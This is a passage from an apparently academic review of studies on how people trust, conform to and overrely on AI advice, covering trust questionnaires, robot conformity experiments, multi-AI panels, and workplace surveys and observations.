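A newer questionnaire measures trust in a single piece of advice. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They gave 385 people in the United Kingdom a description of a patient's symptoms. Each person chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and letting the problem get better on its own. They then read advice from OpenAI's model o3, chose again, and completed several questionnaires. The AI's advice differed from the first choice of 146 people, and the researchers looked at which of them switched.

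| What the questionnaire measured | Correlation with switching to the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| General tendency to trust technology | .07 |
| Trust in the AI system | .24 |
| Trust in this piece of advice | .35 |
| Distrust of this piece of advice | −.19 |

The preprint by Kopka and colleagues (2025) reported .37 for trust in the advice, close to the published .35. Trust predicted following better when the questions were more specific, as one would expect if the situation matters. The general tendency to trust hardly predicted following. However, the difference between .24 and .35 could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

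The specific questions also resemble the behaviour they predict, which may explain part of their advantage over the general questionnaires. People rated statements such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" just after deciding whether to rely on it.

The study also contains a little evidence on the first step of the trust account, that a heavier workload raises trust. People who found the task more mentally demanding trusted the advice slightly less (r = −.14), as did those who felt more short of time (r = −.10). Effort was unrelated to trust. These results don't support that step, but everyone judged just one short case, so their workload probably didn't vary much.

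In a master's thesis from Lisbon, *Exploring Generation Z's Use of AI Advice in Business Decision-Making*, Correia (2024) measured both situational trust and weight of advice. People with higher situational trust moved further towards the AI's advice, and people with more confidence in their own judgement moved less. The evidence is weak because participants answered a survey about two hypothetical business decisions and had nothing at stake. Situational and dispositional trust were also strongly correlated, so the questions about the situation may have captured much of people's general attitude to AI.

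### Why the correlations may be too low

Random noise in either measure weakens a correlation. If consistency is the share of the differences between people's scores that is real and not noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust × consistency of following)

Suppose a good trust questionnaire has a consistency of 0.8, and a measure of following based on a few decisions has a consistency of 0.5. If the true correlation between trust and following is .40, the observed correlation will be about .25. Kopka and colleagues had only one decision from each person, so their measure of following was probably noisier than their measure of trust.

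A single trust score can also hide a relationship. Scharowski and Brühlmann found that trust and distrust are partly separate, and in the health study, trust and distrust predicted following to different degrees. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who thought the assistant was competent lost more confidence in the experts, while people who felt more emotional trust in it lost less. These effects were opposite and nearly equal in size, so a combined trust score would have hidden both.

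Correlations also fall when trust varies little. Everyone in the study by Spillner and colleagues used the same AI, and most people gave it fairly similar ratings. If the spread in trust were half its usual size, a correlation of .40 would drop to about .21. A study with both a very good and a very bad AI would probably find a stronger correlation.

Sometimes a third factor pushes trust and following in opposite directions. Participants in the flood-barrier experiment who said they knew more about AI thought the assistant was less competent, but followed it more. They may have been better at using advice they didn't entirely trust, or too confident in their ability to judge it. Either way, this pattern would weaken the correlation between trust and following, even if trust makes people follow advice.

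Finally, a single rating at the end may not reflect how much trust people had when they followed earlier advice, for example if they noticed an error only afterwards.

### Why the correlations may be too high

Asking about trust at the end can also inflate a correlation, because people may adjust their answers to fit what they have done. To avoid seeming careless, someone who has followed an AI all afternoon may say she trusts it. People who catch an AI's errors also lose trust in it, as seems to have happened to those who avoided the wrong machine instructions in Rejc's study. Both processes would create a correlation between trust and following even if trust did not affect what people did. Correcting the correlation for noise would then only give a more precise estimate of a relationship that trust did not cause, which would make the result more misleading.

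Even if trust does affect whether people follow advice, measuring it may reveal little about whether they follow the right advice. Raees and Papangelis note recent evidence that trust measures are uninformative about appropriate reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason's results show one reason. Higher trust made people more likely to accept wrong answers but less likely to reject right ones, so whether it helped depended on how often the AI was right.

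Asking about trust before each decision avoids some of these problems, but answering may change how much people then depend on the AI. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility for trust questionnaires. A participant who has just given a high trust rating may feel that she should follow the advice, which would inflate the correlation between trust and following. Or the question may remind her to be careful, and she might check the advice more than she normally would. Researchers can test for this by asking only a random half of the participants about their trust and comparing how much advice the two halves follow.

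## Experiments on conformity to AI advice

People sometimes give an answer they don't believe because everyone around them has given it. If they do this with AI too, someone could follow an AI's advice without trusting it, even with plenty of time to check. Psychologists have studied this kind of conformity since the 1950s, and their experiments offer ways to tell whether people believe an answer or only repeat it.

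### Asch's line experiment

*Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiment. Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others was the same length. People answering alone were right 99% of the time. He then put each participant in a group with six to eight actors, who answered aloud first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer, and participants answered wrongly in 37% of these rounds on average. According to *Trust Me on This One*, a study of conformity to voice assistants, 75% of Asch's participants went along with the group at least once.

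Asch thought social pressure explained this. Deutsch and Gerard later distinguished two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, a person is unsure of the answer and thinks the others probably know. In normative conformity, she doesn't want to stand out, and may go along with the group even if she is certain it is wrong.

Trust should predict informational conformity, because someone who expects an AI to be right has reason to give its answer more weight. It doesn't necessarily predict normative conformity, which depends on how much the person minds disagreeing with the group. People may also copy an answer to save effort, for example when they are busy, which requires neither much trust nor any social pressure.

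To tell whether people believe an answer or are just going along with it, researchers can let them answer in private or ask how confident they are. Someone who has come to believe an answer should also give it in private and feel fairly sure of it. People's own explanations are less reliable. Bernotat, Jirak and colleagues (2023), in *Asch Meets HRI*, note that Asch's participants tended to blame their mistakes on their own eyesight or mental abilities, which could be an honest explanation or a way to avoid admitting that they gave in.

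### Groups of robots

*A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) repeated Asch's experiment with robots in place of the actors. Four small humanoid robots gave wrong answers about the lengths of lines and the past tenses of English verbs. People conformed to a group of human actors, but not significantly to the robots. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) found the same difference for the verbs. Shiomi and Hagita also found no significant conformity in the line task, even when their robots looked at one another in turn before answering. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), adults resisted a group of robots, but children aged seven to nine did not.

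Salomons and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy, because people could see for themselves when the robots were wrong. So they chose a game in which nobody can work out the right answer. Thirty people, in two groups of 15, played with three snowman-shaped robots 15 centimetres tall. In each round, the player saw a word such as "irony" and six whimsical drawings, and picked the drawing that best matched it. One group then saw how many players had chosen each drawing, and everyone could change their choice. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose a different drawing from the participant.

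Participants who saw the robots' choices changed their answers to match in 29% of these rounds, compared with 6% for those who did not see them. Many stopped conforming after the robots had been wrong. This suggests informational conformity, since a wish to fit in would not obviously depend on how often the robots were right. Salomons and colleagues attribute the change to a loss of trust, but participants completed the questionnaire only after the last round, so it could not track their trust during the game.

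The 29% is not evidence of overreliance either. The researchers arranged for the participant's first choice to be right in three of the six rounds and the robots' choice to be right in the other three, so someone who always switched would have scored the same as someone who never did.

Uncertainty can explain why people conformed in the drawing game but not in the line task. If a person can see that line B matches and three robots choose line C, she has more reason to doubt the robots than herself. If she has only a vague feeling about which drawing means "irony", the robots' agreement may be the best evidence she has. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) summarises earlier experiments as showing that a difficult task and an apparently competent group increase conformity more than the type of agent does.

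But uncertainty probably doesn't explain everything. Brandstetter and colleagues also included ambiguous items, and people still conformed only to the human group. By contrast, Bernotat and colleagues describe an online experiment by Elson and colleagues in which 119 people judged lines after seven robots had answered. About 48% conformed, even though the task was Asch's original one. Conformity fell in the second half of the session, perhaps because people had noticed that the robots were often wrong. Some of the participants' wrong answers may have been careless mistakes.

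*A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 63 people that tested directly whether robots cause informational conformity, normative conformity or both. The paper concludes that they cause both. This result may not apply to most AI advice, because physical robots that seem to watch a person's choice may create more pressure than text on a screen.

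### Advice from several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how consulting several AI models on the same question affects people's decisions. In their first study, 260 people in Japan predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted a second date. For each of 50 cases, they gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

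Three AIs helped slightly more than one. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. The difference on reoffending was not significant. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. The number of AIs also had no significant effect on how often people switched to the majority's answer.

Agreement among the AIs mattered much more. The table shows the results for panels of three. The last two columns cover only cases where the person was right at first and most of the AIs were wrong, so they measure overreliance.

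| Task | Switched when all three agreed | Switched when two agreed | Gave up a right answer when all three were wrong | Gave up a right answer when two were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 68% | 35% |

It makes sense to follow a unanimous panel more than a divided one. If three AIs were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a unanimous answer would be right about 93% of the time. A two-to-one majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. People who followed unanimous panels therefore overrelied more when the panel was wrong, but that would rarely happen if the AIs' mistakes were independent.

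By the same calculation, a four-to-one majority among five independent AIs would also be right about 93% of the time, because it too leads by three votes. People who only weighed the evidence should therefore have followed it as often as a unanimous panel of three. But participants switched less often after a four-to-one vote, by 10 percentage points for incomes, 18 for reoffending and 21 for dating. Perhaps disagreeing with everyone is uncomfortable and a single ally makes it easier, or perhaps the dissenting AI's explanation gave people a reason to keep their answer.

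However, the AIs were not independent, because they all learned from the same 500 cases. They probably shared some mistakes, and a four-to-one majority may have been less reliable than a unanimous three. Treating each AI as a separate source would be correlation neglect. Commercial language models pose a similar risk because they learn from much of the same text.

Tsuchiya and Baba also asked people to rate how much pressure they felt from the AI, on a scale from 0 to 6. Average ratings were between 1.1 and 1.6 and did not differ significantly with the number of AIs. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine groups, the one with five AIs and the reoffending task (r = .42). With nine tests, there is about a 37% chance of at least one such result even if pressure has no effect. Some participants described pressure in their own words. One wrote,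 "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along".

The study did not measure trust itself, but it included a question about whether the AI seemed more intelligent than the participant. This perception is closer to what should produce informational conformity. Answers to the question correlated significantly with switching in two of the nine groups (.48 and .43). The evidence therefore slightly favours informational conformity, though most of the correlations for both questions were not statistically significant.

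Changes in confidence also suggest that people believed the unanimous answers. Average confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6 when the three AIs agreed with each other, and fell by about 0.2 points when they disagreed. People who had gone along with the AIs without believing them would have had no reason to feel more confident. But these averages include cases in which the AIs agreed with the person from the start, so part of the rise comes from people having their own answers confirmed.

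If people conformed to avoid standing out, making the AIs seem more human should have increased conformity. In a second study, 88 people received advice from three AIs with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. They did not switch significantly more often than people who saw the plain version.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that five AIs helped less because close votes confused people and overloaded them with information. More advisers did mean more reading, because each AI's explanation came with a question to check that the participant had read it. But reported confusion was about the same for one, three and five AIs. A simpler explanation is that a three-to-two vote provides little information. If the AIs' errors were independent, the majority in such a vote would also be right only 70% of the time.

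Agreement can persuade people even when it adds no evidence. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people chat with an AI that encouraged them to eat more healthily. For some, a second AI joined in, raising doubts at first and then accepting the advice in the third of five turns, as the researchers had instructed. Attitudes changed more in these conversations than in those with only one AI. A second AI that never accepted the advice had the opposite effect. Participants reported their own attitudes, so the experiment suggests that their views changed but doesn't show that they ate differently.

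### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, people had to choose an answer, so the researchers could not see whether AI advice made people answer when they would otherwise have admitted ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants all received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose details rarely mentioned in text so that the language model Step 3.5 Flash would almost always get them wrong.

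In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live system sometimes failed to reply, so in a repeat the researchers showed participants wrong answers that the model had given earlier. The rate in the repeat was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for answering "I don't know."

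| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. People using the AI must therefore have lost at least 18 right answers per 100 questions, or about two thirds of those they would have given alone. This is overreliance, because the AI's advice replaced right answers and not only "I don't know" responses.

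Payment raised accuracy with AI only slightly, by 5 to 7 percentage points. People also asked for advice less often, for example on an average of 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in the third experiment. In the fourth, advice appeared automatically, so people could improve only by disregarding it. They may have relied on memory or searched elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this. Based on the averages in the table, paid participants with AI in the third experiment would have lost 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it.

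Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on saying "I don't know". They found no significant sign of this and concluded that payment and AI acted largely independently. That is a fair description in percentage points, but in log-odds, payment had a larger effect when AI was available. In the third experiment, the effect was about 1.4 with AI and 0.4 without it. The first figure is larger because the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, a fourfold increase.

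People seem to have believed the AI's answers. The second experiment asked participants how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while paid participants averaged 37.7 and 73.5. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who is 74% sure should therefore answer, so it is unsurprising that a penalty for mistakes rarely made people decline. Normative conformity is an unlikely explanation because there was no group to fit in with.

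Asking participants to rate their confidence may have changed their behaviour. People without AI declined fewer questions in the second experiment than in the others, and the researchers suspected that the rating encouraged them to guess. The researchers dropped the rating after that experiment, and the effect of AI remained.

None of the experiments measured trust. The researchers say that people may have answered because they trusted the AI, because having an answer made them feel they had less to lose by committing to it, or because a fluent answer kept them from noticing their own doubt. The effect of payment supports an explanation based partly on effort, as it did in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But most of the effect of the AI advice remained when people were paid, and high confidence in a wrong answer looks more like misplaced trust than indifference.

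When an AI is usually right, following it is sensible, and an observer can't tell careful use from blind acceptance. Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong avoids this problem, because every case of following is then an error. However, participants did not know about the selection and had no reason to think that the AI was worse at these questions than at other film trivia, so their behaviour may have been reasonable given what they knew.

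The selection also means that the fall in accuracy says little about AI use in general. Suppose that people given a right answer by the AI would themselves answer correctly 90% of the time. Using the unpaid results of the third experiment, access to AI would then improve accuracy as long as the AI was right on more than about 22% of the questions:

11% + 22% × (90% − 11%) ≈ 28%

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the AI would have to be right about 40% of the time, because people with AI give more wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Either figure is low for current models. Even on these questions, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right, although all three failed the hardest one. The experiments show what happens when an AI is wrong and gives no sign of it, but they don't measure how often that happens. Nobody has yet tested whether an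 AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

### Preferring AI advice without acting on it

The film experiments found a large change in answers but did not measure trust. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who talked to ChatGPT reported much more trust in their adviser than people who talked to a person, but the advice had no significant effect on donations.

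So much trust could have so little effect because ChatGPT hardly ever disagreed with anyone. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave the whole sum to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested giving an average of only £36.70, and it never openly challenged what the person planned to do. Participants who received advice had stated a preference beforehand, and this strongly predicted their final decision, so ChatGPT could seem convincing by recommending what they already intended to do.

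This makes the experiment a weak test of conformity, because people can only conform to advice that differs from their own view. Researchers could test whether trust leads to conformity here by instructing the AI to recommend an amount well above or below the person's first choice.

The result also doesn't rule out a moderate effect on donations. People who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than those who received no advice, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more. Maier and colleagues measured trust after the final decision, so people may have rated the adviser highly because it had approved of their choice. Participants who thought an adviser agreed with them also found it less manipulative, whether it was human or AI.

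People do follow a chatbot that argues for a particular option. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes the Bayreuth savings experiment in full. Participants chose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced it by almost 30. These results are compatible with those of the ChatGPT experiment, since the savings chatbot had an option to promote and ChatGPT mostly adapted to the user.

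### Confidence after conflicting advice

AI advice can also affect people who keep their answer. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much the player had given in return. Participants then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI and made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below the participant's first prediction, so it contained no information about the other player.

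People were less confident after seeing the estimate, and confidence fell most among those who rejected it. Some people kept their answer but came to doubt it, an effect that the switch rate does not measure. This is almost the opposite of normative conformity, in which people change the answer they give without changing what they believe.

AI advice lowered confidence in the money game but more than doubled it in the film experiments. This may be because people in the money game had already made a prediction, which the AI contradicted, whereas most people had little idea what colour the turtle in an animated film was, so the AI gave them an answer. The results from the panels of AIs fit this explanation too, since confidence rose when the AIs agreed with one another and fell when they didn't.

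Initial confidence also affected who followed the advice. Among people whose confidence generally matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This agrees with research on human advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) notes that people ask for advice less when they are confident in their own abilities and more when they are confident in the adviser.

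The larger fall in confidence among people who rejected the advice may be partly a statistical effect. Confident people were more likely to reject it, and a high rating has more room to fall when someone rates the same thing twice. Every participant also received conflicting advice, so some of the overall fall could have come from being asked to reconsider. Comparing them with people who made two predictions without advice would show how much of the fall was due to the AI. Salvador does not describe a measure of trust. Asking about trust before the AI's estimate appeared would help to show why some people kept their answer but lost confidence in it, since those who trusted the AI should have lost the most.

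## Surveys and observations of people using AI at work

Most of the experiments so far gave people an unfamiliar task and a small payment. At work, people decide for themselves when to use an AI, develop habits with it, and may have to answer for its mistakes. Researchers study this by asking workers about AI, watching them use it, and reading records of conversations with it.

### Perceived usefulness and the intention to use AI

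The idea that people place more trust in useful systems comes mostly from surveys, many of which build on the Technology Acceptance Model. In this model, two beliefs shape a person's attitude to a system. Perceived usefulness is the belief that it would improve their work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take little effort. The attitude shapes their intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use. Lee and See's account of trust has much the same structure. The original Technology Acceptance Model doesn't include trust, but researchers who study AI often add it.

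Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, developed questionnaires to measure how useful and how easy to use people believed a computer program to be, and tested them in two studies with 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at .63 with how much people said they used a program, and at .85 with how much they expected to use one in future. The correlations for perceived ease of use were lower, at .45 and .59.

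Using an AI a lot is different from following its wrong advice. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of forms. One clerk uses it for 100 forms, checks every answer and catches 8 of the 10 errors. Another uses it for only 10 forms, checks nothing and follows the single error. Overreliance, measured as the share of wrong answers followed, is 20% for the first clerk and 100% for the second. A researcher who surveyed how much each clerk intended to use the AI would wrongly conclude that the first was the one at risk.

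The surveys are more informative about whether people who find AI more useful also trust it more. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies of 36,403 people in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, trust was 0.75 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of perceived usefulness, and intention to use AI was 0.43 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of trust. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of perceived usefulness on intention, through trust, of about 0.32.

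This estimate combines results from different groups of people. The model has five variables, which form ten pairs, but the studies supplied only 110 correlations in 43 sets, or fewer than three per set on average. A typical study therefore measured only part of the chain. The model also separates perceived usefulness, which leads to trust, from "performance expectancy", which leads to a favourable attitude, although the two beliefs are nearly the same.

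Individual surveys differ on how strongly trust predicts the intention to use AI. The coefficient was .63 in *Psychological factors associated with Chinese users' adoption of AI-generated health education*, which concerns short health videos, but only .02 in *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*. The Saudi analysis also included people's knowledge of AI, the benefits they expected and the risks they saw, so its result means that trust predicted little beyond those answers. People who trusted AI may still have been keener to use it.

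The direction of the effect is also unclear. People may call an AI useful because they already trust it, since a tool that often makes mistakes is not much use. Surveying the same people twice helps a little to separate the two. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed staff at an American state transport department before and after they used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. On average, they found it less useful than they had expected, but their trust and intention to use it hardly changed. Perceived usefulness can therefore fall without an equal fall in trust, at least over a short period. Both did fall among some initial enthusiasts, who moved into a more sceptical group. But the researchers presumably formed these groups from the same ratings, so some of that pattern would appear automatically.

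### Expecting less work and having too much

Shamszare and Choudhury (2023), in *Clinicians’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 265 American healthcare workers in 2021, about a third of them registered nurses. Those who expected AI to reduce their workload trusted it more (a coefficient of .66) and were more favourable to using it in clinical decisions (.74). Trust had a small, non-significant relation to using AI in decisions (.11). In this model, the path through trust therefore accounts for about 9% of the total effect of expected workload reduction on using AI in decisions (.66 × .11 ≈ .07, out of .81).

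"Workload" here means how people expect an AI to affect their work, not how much work they have. A nurse on a quiet ward may expect AI to save her an hour of note-taking, while an overworked colleague may expect it to bring more alerts and forms. The paper obscures this difference when it describes its result as a negative relation between trust and workload that is consistent with earlier research.

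*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 studies, lists this survey alongside another study in which clinicians trusted an AI less as their cognitive workload increased. Both results link more workload to less trust, but the workload differs. In the survey, it is work that people expect the AI to create, while in the other study it is how mentally busy people already are. Neither result suggests that being busy makes people trust AI more.

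Being busy could still raise trust indirectly, if overworked clinicians expect AI to save them more work. Testing this would require asking the same people how much work they have and how much they expect AI to save. Even then, the expectation might result from trust rather than cause it. If a note takes six minutes to write and five to check, an AI draft saves six minutes for a clinician who files it unread, but only one for a clinician who distrusts it and checks it.

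The answers were also mostly guesses about the future, because only 17% of the respondents had used AI in their practice. The survey measured trust with a single question, which respondents may have understood differently. Researchers don't agree on what trust means either. Only 15 of the 40 studies that Mertz and colleagues reviewed defined it explicitly, and no two of those used the same definition.

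### What knowledge workers say about checking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. Each person described three real tasks they had used it for, which left 936 usable examples. For each task, they rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves from 1 to 5, and said whether they had thought critically, which included setting clear goals, checking the output and editing it. They said they had done so in 59% of the examples.

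People reported critical thinking less often when they had more confidence in the AI. Each extra point of confidence halved the odds (a change of −0.69 in log-odds), so someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task would have about a 43% chance if their confidence in the AI were one point higher. People reported critical thinking more often when they had more confidence in themselves (+0.26 in log-odds per point) or in their ability to evaluate the AI's answer (+0.31).

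General trust in generative AI had no relation to critical thinking (−0.01). This fits the idea that situational trust matters more than dispositional trust, since confidence in an AI for the task at hand is close to situational trust. But general trust may still have an effect. If people who trust AI in general also feel more confident in it on each task, that effect will appear as an effect of task confidence in a model that includes both, as Lee and colleagues suggest.

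The survey did not rate workload or time pressure, but people explained in their own words why they had not thought critically, or what had made it difficult:

| Reason | People who gave it (of 319) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI or reliance on it | 83 |
| Difficulty improving the AI's answer | 72 |
| Not knowing enough to inspect the answer | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
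| The AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| Checking was not their job | 11 |

Both explanations of overreliance appear in these answers. One person asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and never thought about checking the result because they knew it could do that. A sales representative who risked losing the job by missing a daily quota wrote that sales workers "don't have much room to ponder over the result". The counts can't show which reason matters more, because people mentioned whatever came to mind, and someone who wrote about trust may also have been in a hurry.

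Experiments rarely include consequences like the ones these workers described. A pharmacist double-checked a document for her professional record because a mistake might lead to suspension. In all, 116 people said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes. People can also check less when verification is someone else's responsibility, as did a marketing writer who left it to another part of the team.

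Employers can increase employees' trust in an AI tool while also making them responsible for the risk of using it. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) describes an AI search tool for questions about human resources. One participant thought that colleagues believed its answers because it was an internal company system. An internal tool may seem reliable because of who provides it, before people have any experience of its accuracy. Another participant explained that the company told users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you", and wondered how to persuade anyone to use it on those terms. Many employees checked the tool's answers or compared them with other sources.

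The survey by Lee and colleagues did not record whether the AI's answers were right, so it does not measure overreliance. They also noticed that some participants confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it.

### Watching people delegate

People may also misjudge how closely they supervise an AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company, who thought aloud as they worked with an AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before the task, the 12 participants with less data science experience tended to report keeping more control over AI than they then did, by about one point on a five-point scale. The 8 experts' reports matched their behavior on average. The question was about people's usual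 work, so some may have behaved differently because the task was unfamiliar. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people report their own checking.

The task came from a real hiring test. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. They had to invent a stand-in for leaving, and the agent tended to do this badly. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, then have the model predict that label from hours worked. Such a model scores over 90% accuracy, but its predictions give no information about who will leave. Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it.

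The more people left to the agent, the more of the task they finished (a rank correlation of .59) and the less they understood the result (−.73). One designer sent only two prompts, the first mostly copied from the instructions. He produced everything the task required but could not explain how the model worked.

According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The results support this only weakly. People who pasted the instructions into the AI scored 51% for validity on average, against 65% for those who explored the data and divided up the task. But the paper reports significant correlations between delegation and only two measures, completion and understanding, not validity. People who worked slowly also had fewer chances to make the main mistake, because some never got as far as training a model. Among the participants who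 trained one, 4 of 6 experts and 7 of 9 novices made the mistake.

People who trusted AI more before the task were more confident in their results (.68) and more satisfied with using AI (.53), but their trust did not predict how complete or valid their work was. They also tended to report a lower mental load, though this relation was not significant. The trust measure included how comfortable people were with delegating, so it mixes an attitude toward AI with a willingness to rely on it.

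The participant with the least trust, another designer, relied on the agent anyway. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," she said. She finished 63% of the task, reported a high mental load and gave her confidence in the result the lowest possible rating. By contrast, a data scientist with high trust in AI did much of the work by hand because he did not know the data. In both cases, the participant's ability to do the task explains their behavior better than their trust does.

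The recordings also show why counting checks can mislead. Two designers read the agent's output closely, one of them almost line by line, but both scored only 38% for validity. One said she could not "really pick out issues" but would keep reading. In a later exercise without AI, 70% of participants noticed that an analysis left out people who did not use the product. Nobody noticed that the text misdescribed a correlation of almost zero, an error that could be found only by comparing a sentence with the figures.

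All participants had the same 30 minutes for a test that normally allows several days, so the study can't show how a deadline changes delegation. Its correlations are also very uncertain because they come from 20 people at one company, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies.

### Questions and objections in real conversations

Researchers can study far more people through records of conversations than by watching them work. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from a collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another of ChatGPT chats that users had agreed to make available. The chats cover all kinds of use, not only work.

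A language model sorted the users' messages. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of these responses, the user asked the AI to support its answer (e.g. "Are you sure?") or disputed it. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was only 10% higher. If 10 users normally asked for support for every 100 who carried on, 11 would do so after an uncertain answer. Kim and colleagues found a larger effect on reported internet searches, but the two results are hard to compare. In real conversations, an AI may express doubt mainly about difficult questions, and it often hedges only mildly.

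The subject of the conversation mattered somewhat more. Users questioned most of the answers in 14% of conversations about technical help but only 5% of those about writing. Someone who runs faulty code soon sees an error message, but someone reading a weak paragraph gets no such signal. Users who questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, mostly because of differences between conversations rather than because one question prompted another.

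These records leave out much of the relevant checking. A user who opens another tab, confirms the answer and carries on looks the same as one who believed it at once. Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were right, so carrying on may have been the correct response. They had no ratings of trust or workload, so a user who never asks questions could be trusting, busy or already well informed.

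In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), who also ran the flood-barrier experiment, gave 199 people six factual questions with chatbot answers, half of which were wrong. A browser extension logged the websites people visited, which recorded checks that would otherwise have been hidden. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and less on the answer in front of them. Some checked regardless of the context, and others accepted the chatbot's answers by default.

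This seems to conflict with the survey by Lee and colleagues, where general trust had no relation to critical thinking. But the six questions were all short and factual, so the situation changed little and lasting differences between people were easier to detect. The surveyed workers described tasks as different as writing emails and finding case law. Lasting habits could also explain why some conversations contain so many more questions than others, although Biswas and Lin could not track individual users across conversations.

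### Comparing busy and quiet periods

None of these studies recorded how busy people were each time they accepted an answer. Workplace records could provide this information if they include the AI's recommendation, the worker's decision and the number of cases waiting. A hospital could then compare how often the same radiologist agrees with an AI when the queue is long and when it is short. Lasting differences between radiologists in skill and trust would not affect this comparison.

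Busy periods may bring different cases, however. Suppose that doctors always accept 95% of an AI's right recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. On quiet shifts the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and on busy shifts, which bring more routine cases, it is wrong in 5%:

quiet shifts: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5% accepted

busy shifts: 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 92.3% accepted

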